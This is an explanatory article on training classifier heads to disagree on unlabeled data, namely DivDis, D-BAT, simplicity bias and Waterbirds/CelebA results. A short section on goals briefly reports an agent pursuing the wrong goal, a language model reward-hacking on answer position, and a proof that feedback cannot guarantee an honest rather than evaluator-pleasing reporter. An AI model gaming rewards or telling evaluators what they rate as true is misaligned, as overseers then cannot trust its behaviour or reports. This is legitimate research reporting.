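# Training classifier heads to disagree on unlabeled data: DivDis, D-BAT and later methods

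## Why labeled data can fit several rules at once

Disagreement training is a family of machine-learning methods for cases where more than one rule fits the labeled examples. Ordinary training produces a single classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into classes, and it learns only one rule even when several fit. Disagreement training instead trains several classifiers to reproduce the labels while giving different answers on a separate set of unlabeled inputs. The two best-known methods, DivDis and D-BAT, both appeared in 2022.

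*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023), the paper that introduced DivDis, illustrates the problem with cows and camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses only the background will both label every photograph correctly. Given a cow in a desert, the first outputs "cow" and the second outputs "camel", and the training photographs give no reason to prefer either answer.

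The labeled training photographs are the source data. The target data are the unlabeled inputs, perhaps a folder of animal pictures that includes some cows on sand. The animal is the intended feature, the property that the label is meant to track. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the source data but not in general.

The correlation is complete when the spurious feature predicts the label on every source example. More often it is incomplete. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of the same thought experiment, in which *most* cows stand in green pastures. If a few cows stand on beaches, the background rule gets those few wrong, and a training method can find the mistakes and give them more weight. Under complete correlation, the rule makes no such mistakes on the source examples.

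The problem also occurs in medicine. Lee and colleagues point to a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a thin chest drain. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones for whom a diagnosis is useful.

### Near-optimal hypotheses

A hypothesis is a rule from inputs to labels. Lee and colleagues describe the ambiguity as a set of hypotheses. Let *F* be all the functions the classifier could become, and let *L*(*f*) be the expected loss of a function *f* on data drawn the way the source data were drawn, where loss is a number that grows with the errors. For a small tolerance ε ≥ 0, the near-optimal set is

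*F*ε = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }.

Every member of this set does well on both the source data and fresh data of the same kind. This makes the ambiguity hard to notice, because trained classifiers are usually tested on held-back labeled examples, and the animal rule and the background rule score the same on held-back photographs of cows on grass.

If the loss is the error rate, a background rule that fails on 5% of the source data is excluded from the set of rules with loss at most ε when ε is below 0.05. If the background is completely correlated with the label, the rule has zero loss, so no choice of ε excludes it.

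The near-optimal set is far too large to search. Lee and colleagues shrink it by treating two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every target input. With two classes and *n* target inputs, there are then at most 2ⁿ different hypotheses, which is still huge but finite. The choice of target data therefore determines which differences between functions matter. For example, if the target data contain no cows on sand and no camels on grass, the animal rule and the background rule count as the same hypothesis.

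### Simplicity bias

Classifiers are ordinarily trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means adjusting the classifier until its average loss on the labeled data is as low as possible. When many functions reach the minimum, ERM gives no basis for choosing among them, so the result depends on the optimizer. For neural networks, the optimizer is some form of gradient descent, which makes a long series of small corrections to the network's weights. Networks trained this way have a strong tendency, known as simplicity bias, to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others.

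Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the idea precise enough to test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets from features of known difficulty, which they measured as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. They also built an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image has a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to find the label.

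Four standard image networks learned only the digit in images that each combined a digit with a photograph. The researchers tested this by scrambling one half of each image at a time and measuring performance on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). The score fell from 1.0 to about 0.5 when the digits were scrambled, but stayed at 1.0 when the photographs were scrambled. One of the four networks reached 95.4% when it had to use the photographs alone, so the photographs were not especially hard to learn from.

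The bias was stronger on the synthetic data. A network trained on data with one easy feature and 249 harder ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the easy one. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the easy feature, limiting it to 95% accuracy, and left the harder features perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the easy feature and reached only about 95% accuracy. Changing the optimizer, activation function or scale of the starting weights made no difference.

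Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to have a clear gap in difficulty, and they conjecture that the results extend to natural data. This is plausible for the cows, since the colour of the ground is surely easier to pick up than the shape of an animal. But the bias does harm only where the spurious feature is also the easy one. The theory doesn't guarantee this, so it remains an assumption about each dataset.

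### Why new seeds and ordinary ensembles seldom help

An obvious remedy is to train the network again with a different random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and the order in which it sees examples. Each new seed might lead the network to a different rule, and one could then average the resulting models into an ensemble.

Shah and colleagues tried this on two kinds of data. In one dataset, an easy feature could give at most 75% accuracy, while several harder features were perfectly predictive. Every independently trained network learned the easy feature and made mistakes on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. In the other dataset, all the features were equally hard. Different networks learned different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. Changing the seed therefore produces variety when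 the candidate rules are about equally easy, but very little when one rule is easier than the rest, which is the case that matters here.

Later work on random seeds is consistent with this, but shows that the variation can be large. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained to classify strings of parentheses. The training examples fit two rules: the parentheses nest properly, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Some models learned one rule and some the other. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), retraining an agent with a new seed could change whether it pursued objects by colour or by shape. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six speech recognizers that differed only in their seeds. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out speech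 like the training data, but spanned 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings.

Training fifty models from different random seeds might recover several rules if the rules are close in difficulty. But test data from the training distribution can't show which seed produced which rule, and the ordinary loss doesn't reward a new model for differing from earlier ones. In a toy problem with three usable input dimensions, Lee and colleagues also found that independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so no model relied on a single dimension.

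Training fifty full models also takes a lot of compute, so people look for ensembles that need less. BatchEnsemble, for example, shares one matrix of weights per layer and gives each member only two short vectors that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a Deep Ensemble, whose members are fully separate networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, BatchEnsemble reached 93.8% accuracy, a single network 94.1% and the Deep Ensemble 95.2%. More importantly, BatchEnsemble's members differed much less in their predictions. A measure of this difference, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the Deep Ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, it was 0.010 and 0.277. In a smaller test on handwritten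 digits, the BatchEnsemble members gave almost the same answer everywhere and had nearly parallel weights.

The study used small networks, and Zamyatin and colleagues note that the BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with wider networks and longer training. The experiments also used ordinary labels, with no second rule planted for a member to find. The separate networks did disagree, so the result counts against ensembles that share most of their weights but is weak evidence about ensembles in general. It is relevant to DivDis, which also shares weights. Members that share most of their parameters and train on the same labels can easily end up as copies of one model unless a term in the loss makes them differ.

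### Waterbirds and CelebA

These methods are tested mainly on two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The label is either waterbird, which covers seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, or landbird, which covers all other species. The spurious feature is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

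CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 annotated attributes. In the usual version of the task the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In each dataset, two labels and two values of the spurious feature make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
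| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the CelebA training set, about 94% of the blond people are women, but the non-blond people split almost evenly between women and men. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background helps predict both labels.

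Average accuracy is a poor guide on such data. A rule that looks only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95%, and wrong on every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The background rule scores 0% on this measure. A coin flip scores 50%, so a lower score means that a classifier is systematically wrong about some group.

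Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on the Waterbirds test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks had classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, they fit the 56 training images of waterbirds on land but learned nothing from them that applied reliably to new ones.

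In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023), the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger. On Waterbirds, it was 84.42% when 70% of the training images followed the pattern. It fell to 71.31% at 95%, 48.74% at 99% and 30.33% at 100%, so the last percentage point alone lowered it by 18 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 62.22% to 40.00% over the same range, while average accuracy only fell from 93.56% to 93.16%.

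Lee and colleagues study the case where the correlation is 100%. They make completely correlated (CC) versions of the datasets by keeping only the majority groups in the source data. For Waterbirds-CC, they drop the 240 images in which bird and background conflict. They use the original validation images, without labels, as target data, and bird and background conflict in 599 of those 1,199 images. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% on the worst group of Waterbirds-CC, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

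For CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues use four pairs of attributes other than hair colour and gender, because tying hair colour completely to gender would require deleting the non-blond women, the largest group in the dataset. In one pair, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick. In another, the label is "attractive" and the spurious feature is a smile. Scores on CelebA and CelebA-CC therefore belong to different tasks and are not directly comparable.

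Both datasets also contain some wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses both datasets as main benchmarks and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### When the rule is a goal

The same ambiguity is a concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because a reward can fit two goals just as a label can fit two features. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully past it to the end of the level. A language model made the same kind of mistake in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), where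 the correct choice in every training question was option A and the model learned the position. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a case with higher stakes, in which a system that reports what it believes earns the same reward as one that reports what its evaluators would rate as true, as long as the evaluators make no mistakes. They prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee the honest system, even if all of the feedback is correct. In ordinary training, the optimizer determines which goal the system learns. A method that listed the candidate goals would at least let people see them and choose.

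### The common recipe

DivDis and D-BAT both train classifiers to fit the source labels but disagree on the target data, then choose among them. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), the D-BAT paper, describes this as agreeing where the training data determine the answer and interpreting the rest differently. DivDis trains several heads, which are separate output layers on one shared network, while D-BAT trains separate models one after another.

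In rough terms, one head in the cow and camel example learns to classify by background, as simplicity bias would predict, so it outputs "camel" for a cow on sand. A second head is penalized for matching the first on such pictures but must still output "cow" for every cow on grass. Classifying by the animal satisfies both requirements. Both heads fit the source labels, so choosing the right one requires information from outside the source data, and the pictures on which they disagree are where to look for it. One correctly labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough.

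## DivDis: heads whose predictions are statistically independent

Lee and colleagues named DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", after its two stages. The first stage trains the heads, and the second picks one of them, usually with the help of a few target labels. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) consider the first stage critical, because the second can't compensate if no head has learned the intended rule.

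### One training step

The network has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and *N* heads, each of which turns that list into a probability for every class. The heads are linear, so each one only takes weighted sums of the numbers. All heads receive the same list, so two heads can rely on different features only if the backbone preserves both. *N* is 2 in most of the experiments.

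Each training step uses two batches, one of labeled source examples and one of unlabeled target inputs. Both go through the backbone and all the heads. The loss has three parts.

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy on the source batch. For each example, this is the negative natural log of the probability the head gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693. Each head has its own cross-entropy term, so they all have to fit the source labels.

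The second part is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target batch. For heads *i* and *j*, let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of target inputs on which head *i* predicts class *a* and head *j* predicts class *b*. Let *p*ᵢ(*a*) and *p*ⱼ(*b*) be the shares for each head separately. Then

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*ᵢ(*a*) *p*ⱼ(*b*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. The formula compares the actual joint shares with the shares that would result if the heads were independent. It equals zero when they are independent, so that one head's prediction tells nothing about the other's, and it is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

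The third part prevents an easy way out. A head that outputs "cow" for every target input is independent of every other head, because a constant carries no information. Lee and colleagues therefore compare each head's average prediction on the target batch with a label distribution *q* that the user chooses:

*R*(*i*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*a*) ln [ *p*ᵢ(*a*) / *q*(*a*) ].

This is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the joint shares and the product of the separate shares. If *q* assigns a probability of one half to each of two classes, a head that always outputs "cow" has a KL term of 0.693, and a head that outputs each class equally often has a KL term of zero.

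The full loss is

Σ *C*(*i*) + λ₁ Σ *I*(*i*, *j*) + λ₂ Σ *R*(*i*),

where *C*(*i*) is the cross-entropy of head *i*, the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user sets. One gradient step then adjusts the backbone and all the heads together, and the process repeats with new batches until the loss stops falling.

Lee and colleagues suggest setting the distribution *q* to the label shares in the source data if the target data are likely to have similar ones. In Waterbirds-CC, 77% of the source images show landbirds. A head that classifies the target images by bird would predict "landbird" for 78% of them, so its KL term would be almost zero. A head that classifies by background would predict "landbird" for only half of them, because half of the target images have land backgrounds, and its KL term would be about 0.17 nats. The term therefore slightly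 favours the intended rule here. If the share of landbirds had changed between source and target, the same *q* could penalise that rule.

Lee and colleagues treat the KL term as optional. Leaving it out lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC by about five points but made almost no difference on two of the CelebA-CC tasks. They also tried a range of values for *q* on Waterbirds, and even 0.1 gave close to 80% worst-group accuracy, so the exact value does not seem to matter much there.

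### Estimating mutual information from soft predictions

DivDis estimates the joint probability *p*(*a*, *b*) from the two heads' predicted probabilities. For each target input, it multiplies the probability that head *i* gives to class *a* by the probability that head *j* gives to class *b*, then averages these products over the batch. It doesn't count how often the heads choose each pair of classes, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count doesn't.

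Take a batch of four pictures and two heads that are always 90% confident, one of which classifies by background and the other by animal:

| Target picture | Background head: probability of "cow" | Animal head: probability of "cow" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Camel on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
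| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The estimated share of examples on which both heads predict "cow" is 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5. The same holds for the other three combinations, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose the second head also classifies by background. The products become 0.81, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.01, and their average is 0.41 instead of 0.25. The mutual information is then 0.222 nats, and gradient descent reduces it by making the two heads' predictions less dependent on each other.

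If the two identical heads were completely confident, their mutual information would be 0.693 nats. At 60% confidence, it would be less than 0.001. The heads can therefore reduce this term just by becoming less confident on the target inputs, without changing any predicted label. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that DivDis has no term to counteract this, such as a penalty on uncertain predictions. The cross-entropy term rewards confidence only on source examples.

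The calculation takes about a dozen lines of code. In the public *DivDis* repository, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) keep the loss in one file that all the experiments share. Anyone who reuses the loss weights should check how the code averages over pairs of heads. The code printed in the paper makes an *N* × *N* grid of mutual information values, sets all entries except those above the diagonal to zero, and averages over the whole grid. With two heads, this divides the mutual information by four. The formula in the paper adds up the pairs, and if it counts each pair in both orders, it doubles the mutual information. The same λ₁ then weights the mutual information one-eighth as much in the code as in the formula.

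### Why independence and not opposition

Lee and colleagues chose not to reward disagreement directly because, in an extreme case, two heads can disagree on every target input while using the same feature. This happens in a two-class problem when the second head always outputs the opposite class from the first. If the first head classifies by background, the second does too, but with the class names swapped.

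Mutual information is high in this case, because anyone who knows one head's prediction also knows the other's. Suppose that two heads each predict each class half of the time and agree on a share *s* of the target inputs. Their mutual information is then

ln 2 + *s* ln *s* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*).

| Share of target inputs on which the heads agree | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
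| 90% | 0.368 |
| 75% | 0.131 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.131 |
| 10% | 0.368 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

The values are symmetric around 50%. Two heads that start as copies of each other reduce their loss by disagreeing more often until they disagree on half of the inputs, and any further disagreement raises the loss again.

However, a head that always predicted the opposite of a background head would label cows on grass as camels, which contradicts the source labels. A network could fit those labels and still make the opposite predictions on target data only by recognizing which images come from the target data and reversing its rule for them. The extreme case is therefore a serious concern mainly when the target inputs look different from the source inputs, or when the disagreement term is strong enough to override the labels.

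Independence also has the drawback of fixing how often the heads disagree. Lee and colleagues write that independence "directly implies disagreement", but the amount depends on how often each head predicts each class. If two independent heads each predict "cow" for 90% of the target inputs, both predict "cow" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both predict "camel" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they disagree on only 18%. The maximum at those rates is 20%, reached when the heads never both predict "camel" on the same input. Setting *q* to one half for each class would push both heads towards more balanced predictions and so more disagreement, but it would be the wrong setting if 90% of the animals really were cows.

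Real features need not be independent in the target data. Suppose that animal and background are each evenly split but match in 90% of the target pictures. The correct pair of heads then has a mutual information of 0.368 nats, while an evenly split pair that disagrees on an arbitrary half of the pictures has zero. Daniels and colleagues state more generally that the DivDis loss is proper, meaning that the correct hypotheses have the lowest possible loss, only when the features have zero mutual information on the target data.

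The Waterbirds target images meet this condition almost exactly. Waterbirds make up 133 of the 599 images with water backgrounds and 133 of the 600 with land backgrounds (22% in both cases), so the background gives almost no information about the type of bird. This makes Waterbirds-CC a favourable test for DivDis. Images collected in the wild would probably meet the condition less well, since cows, for example, spend more time on grass than on sand.

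### Two heads on a square

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a two-dimensional toy problem. The inputs are points in a square centred on the origin. The source data contain only points from the upper-left quarter, which belong to one class, and the lower-right quarter, which belong to the other. The target data cover the whole square, and the true class depends only on whether a point lies left or right of the vertical axis.

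Many rules fit the source labels. The vertical axis separates the two classes, as do the horizontal axis and any straight line through the centre that crosses the two empty quadrants. On the target data, the vertical axis classifies every point correctly, the horizontal axis half of them, and the diagonal midway between the axes three quarters. Ordinary training tends to find a boundary close to this diagonal, because the diagonal stays as far as possible from the source points on both sides.

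Two such lines disagree on the target points that lie between them. The horizontal and vertical axes disagree on the whole upper-right and lower-left quarters, which make up half of the square. Every other pair of suitable lines disagrees on less than half. Each line also divides the square into equal parts, so the heads' predictions are balanced. Among straight-line rules, the two axes are therefore the only pair that fits the source labels with zero mutual information, and one of them is the intended rule.

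In the experiment, both heads learned much the same boundary for roughly the first 100 iterations, so the mutual information rose while the cross-entropy fell. Both quantities then fell together as the heads moved apart, until each relied on a different coordinate. One head reached a much higher target accuracy than ERM. This order makes sense because two untrained heads have little in common to penalize, and the penalty becomes large only once both have confidently learned the same rule.

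Lee and colleagues then made the problem harder by adding noise to the horizontal coordinate of the source points. The vertical boundary then misclassified some source points while the horizontal one still misclassified none, so the ordinary training loss favored the wrong rule. DivDis still recovered both boundaries. This is a mild version of the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues studied, with two features instead of 250.

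DivDis's success on this problem depends on the target data as well as the method. Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear heads, 500 labeled points and 5,000 unlabeled ones. DivDis again recovered both axes when the target points covered all four quarters evenly, but it did not find the vertical boundary when they came only from the two quarters that the source data leave empty. The two axes give opposite predictions on every point in those quarters, so their mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, and the loss pushes the heads towards another pair of boundaries.

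### Twenty heads, and three dimensions

When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the same square, the boundaries spanned the whole range from horizontal to vertical, including the diagonal. Only the two axes are independent of each other, so the 20 heads can't all be, and they spread out as a compromise. On their project page, Lee and colleagues compare the loss to a "repulsive force in function space" and write that many heads densely cover the functions compatible with the data.

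A fan of lines is easy to cover, however, because a single angle describes each line. The rules a large image network could learn differ in far more ways, and 20 heads are few by comparison. On image benchmarks, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two hypotheses, and DivDis did worse as the number of heads grew large, for example to 64.

Extra heads can help when there are more than two features to find. Lee and colleagues tested this on images made of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number picture from 66.5% to 75.1%. The best accuracy on the hardest picture, a small photograph, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely above chance. So DivDis did not find all four features, even with one head for each.

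Lee and colleagues used a three-dimensional version of the toy problem to compare DivDis with separately trained models. They trained two, three and five heads, and the same numbers of independent models. For each head or model, they calculated the correlation between its predictions and each of the three input coordinates, then scaled the three correlations to add up to one. The scaled values can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where a head or model in a corner uses only one coordinate and one in the middle uses all three equally.

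The DivDis heads lay much closer to the corners than the independent models, which clustered near the middle. The comparison isolates the effect of the loss well, since the independent models differed only in their random seeds. But no coordinate was much easier to learn than the others, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases where one feature is so easy that a network hardly learns the rest. The noisy version of the square is closer to that situation.

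### Cost

A DivDis training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ERM step, because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Smaller batches reduce both but make the estimate of the joint shares noisier.

Additional heads add few parameters and little computation. In the experiment with the stitched images, the network had 3,428 parameters with two heads and 3,496 with four, or 34 more for each extra head. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which trains separate models, needed 27,152 parameters for eight models. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of heads (20 heads make 190 pairs), but each pair only requires arithmetic on predictions the network has already produced.

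### Choosing the weights

The user has to set λ₁, the weight on mutual information, and λ₂, the weight on the KL term. Lee and colleagues used these values:

| Task | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, MNIST-CIFAR, chest X-rays | 10 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 0.1, 1, 10, 100 |
| Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC | 10 | 0, 10 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 1000 | 0, 0.1 |

MultiNLI is a language task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The weight λ₁ used for MultiNLI is a hundred times the value used for most of the image tasks, so a value that works for images may not be a good default for text.

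Methods for spurious correlations usually need group labels for tuning, which annotate held-out examples with both the label and the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues argue that a user can tune DivDis's weights with labeled source data alone. They trained it with all 16 combinations of weights in the Waterbirds row and measured average accuracy on held-out source data, along with average and worst-group accuracy on target data. Settings that did well on one of these three measures also tended to do well on the other two. A second grid on CelebA, averaged over three random seeds, showed a similar pattern.

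This would be convenient, but the evidence consists of two grids, and the Waterbirds grid used the ordinary dataset. In that dataset, 5% of source images have an unusual background, and a head that relies on the background misclassifies them. Source accuracy therefore gives some indication of which rule a head has learned.

Under complete correlation, no such images exist, and source accuracy can only be used to tell when λ₁ is too high, because the disagreement term may then cause the heads to misclassify source examples. When λ₁ is too low, the heads stay copies of each other and source accuracy stays high. With λ₁ at zero, DivDis amounts to ordinary training with a spare head, which would do very well on held-out source data, so a user who tuned only on source accuracy would have no reason to turn the disagreement term on.

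The published comparison with other methods also used more information than source labels. Lee and colleagues tuned DivDis once on worst-group target accuracy and once on average target accuracy, both of which require target labels. On Waterbirds, its worst-group test accuracy was 85.6% when tuned on worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when tuned on average accuracy. For Just Train Twice, a method that retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong, the figures were 86.7% and 62.5%. DivDis therefore lost much less accuracy when tuned without group labels. On CelebA, Just Train Twice fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, while DivDis scored 55.0% both times, though that stability is less impressive at such a low accuracy.

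Daniels and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues and write that DivDis offers no principled way to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training. They seem to be right when the correlation is complete, at least about tuning on source accuracy. Tuning the weight on the diversity term may not be enough either. Benoit and colleagues varied this weight for several mixtures of target data, using images that pair a digit with a photograph. Larger weights generally gave better results, but even the best weight for each mixture did not make up for target data that didn't suit the loss.

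## D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) rewards direct disagreement, which Lee and colleagues decided against. It trains one model normally, then a second that must fit the same source labels but make different predictions on the target data. Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate this with an African crowned crane. Suppose model 1 recognizes the bird by a simple feature, perhaps its spiky crest, and so also outputs "crane" for an unlabeled picture of a porcupine. The penalty for agreeing about the porcupine then pushes model 2 towards a feature the porcupine lacks, such as the crane's beak or red throat pouch.

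### A worst-case bound on the target error

D-BAT comes from domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained on one distribution performs on another. Let *f*₁ be a model that fits the source data, and let *t* be the correct labeling of the target data. Write *D*(*f*, *g*) for the share of target inputs on which *f* and *g* give different labels. The target error of *f*₁ is *D*(*f*₁, *t*), and measuring it requires target labels.

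Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one model is optimal on both the source data and the target data. In the cow and camel example, a model that classifies by the animal would be one. Let *M* be the set of all models that are optimal on the source data. By the assumption, *M* contains a model that gives the same answers as *t* on the target data, so

*D*(*f*₁, *t*) ≤ max *D*(*f*₁, *g*),

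where the maximum runs over all *g* in *M*. The right-hand side involves no target labels. One can estimate it by looking for a model that fits the source labels and differs from *f*₁ on as many target inputs as possible, and this is the model that D-BAT trains second.

The assumption fails if the same input should have different labels in the two datasets, for example because two hospitals use different criteria to classify tissue as diseased. No model is then optimal for both hospitals, and *f*₁ could make more errors than the bound allows.

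Domain adaptation theory already had a similar quantity called discrepancy, which takes the maximum over all models, whether or not they fit the source labels. Limiting the maximum to *M* makes it smaller and the bound tighter, but the bound can still be very loose. Suppose that 40 of 100 target pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. A model that classifies by background gets those 40 wrong, and a model that classifies by animal disagrees with it on the same 40. If no model in *M* disagreed with the background model more than that, the bound would be exact. But a flexible network might fit every source label and still contradict the background model on all 100 target pictures. The bound would then be 100%, which is useless because it holds for any model.

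Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested how well a bound of this kind works in practice. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two models as their rate of disagreement on the target data minus their rate on the source data. To bound a trained model's error, they train a critic, a second classifier, to maximize this discrepancy. The target error is then at most the source error plus the discrepancy and a small allowance for sampling. The bound assumes that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy with the model as the correct labeling does. This is a weaker assumption than D-BAT's because no critic has to match the correct labeling.

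To keep the bound useful, the method allows only linear critics, which take weighted sums of the features or scores that the trained model already computes. Across 11 image datasets, the bound held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used the model's output scores and in all cases when it used the full features. The best of four earlier methods for predicting accuracy avoided overestimating it in only 30% of cases. However, the bounds were less precise, missing the true accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points with the scores and 28 with the full features, compared with about 7 for the most precise earlier method. The bound based on scores also held in only 75% of cases for models trained to represent source and target inputs similarly, because this limits how differently a critic can treat them.

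These results support the inequality behind D-BAT, at least for simple critics. But the inequality limits only the error of model 1 and guarantees nothing about model 2. If model 1 already classifies by the animal, the model that disagrees with it most is probably bad. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore describe the aim as spreading several models across *M* so that at least one is close to the correct labeling, though someone still has to find out which one.

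### The agreement loss

Like DivDis, D-BAT works with predicted probabilities instead of counts, and it minimizes a smooth measure of agreement. With two classes, 0 and 1, let *p*₁(0) and *p*₁(1) be the probabilities that model 1 gives them for some target input, and let *p*₂(0) and *p*₂(1) be those of model 2. The agreement loss on that input is

*A* = −ln [ *p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0) ].

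The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would pick different classes if each sampled a class independently from its own probabilities. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose that model 1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. If model 2 also gives it 0.9, the chance of different picks is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the loss is 1.71. The table gives the loss for other combinations:

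| Model 1's probability for class 1 | Model 2 gives it 0.9 | Model 2 gives it 0.5 | Model 2 gives it 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Where model 1 is undecided, model 2's answer does not affect the disagreement loss. The pressure to disagree is therefore strongest on inputs where model 1 is confident, including those where it is confidently wrong.

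The table also shows how D-BAT avoids two problems of DivDis: heads that are unsure and heads that give every input the same label. An unsure model 2 has a loss of 0.69 per input, and it can reduce this only by committing to the opposite answer from model 1. If model 1 is 90% confident and predicts each class half the time, a model 2 that gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 on every target input has an average loss of 0.96, which is higher than if it were unsure. D-BAT therefore needs no extra term to rule out constant predictions.

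D-BAT's loss is also easier to use with small batches because it is a sum over single inputs. It is well defined even for a batch of one, whereas estimating mutual information requires a large batch.

Pagliardini and colleagues go further and call mutual information the wrong measure. Their example is the square on which Lee and colleagues tried DivDis, but with target points only in the two quarters that the source data leave empty. They fix the horizontal axis as model 1's boundary and compare every straight boundary model 2 could have. Disagreement is greatest when model 2's boundary is the vertical axis, which is the intended rule, but mutual information is lowest when it is the diagonal. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis fails in this case. The objection doesn't apply to Lee and colleagues' own target points, which covered the whole square.

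### Training the models one after another

Model 2 minimizes its cross-entropy on the source data plus α times the agreement loss on the target data, where α is a weight that the user sets. The procedure for two classes is:

1. Train model 1 on the source data by ERM, then leave its weights alone.
2. Give model 2 random starting weights.
3. Draw a labeled source example and an unlabeled target input, and compute both models' probabilities for the target input.
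4. Adjust model 2's weights to reduce the combined loss, and return to step 3.

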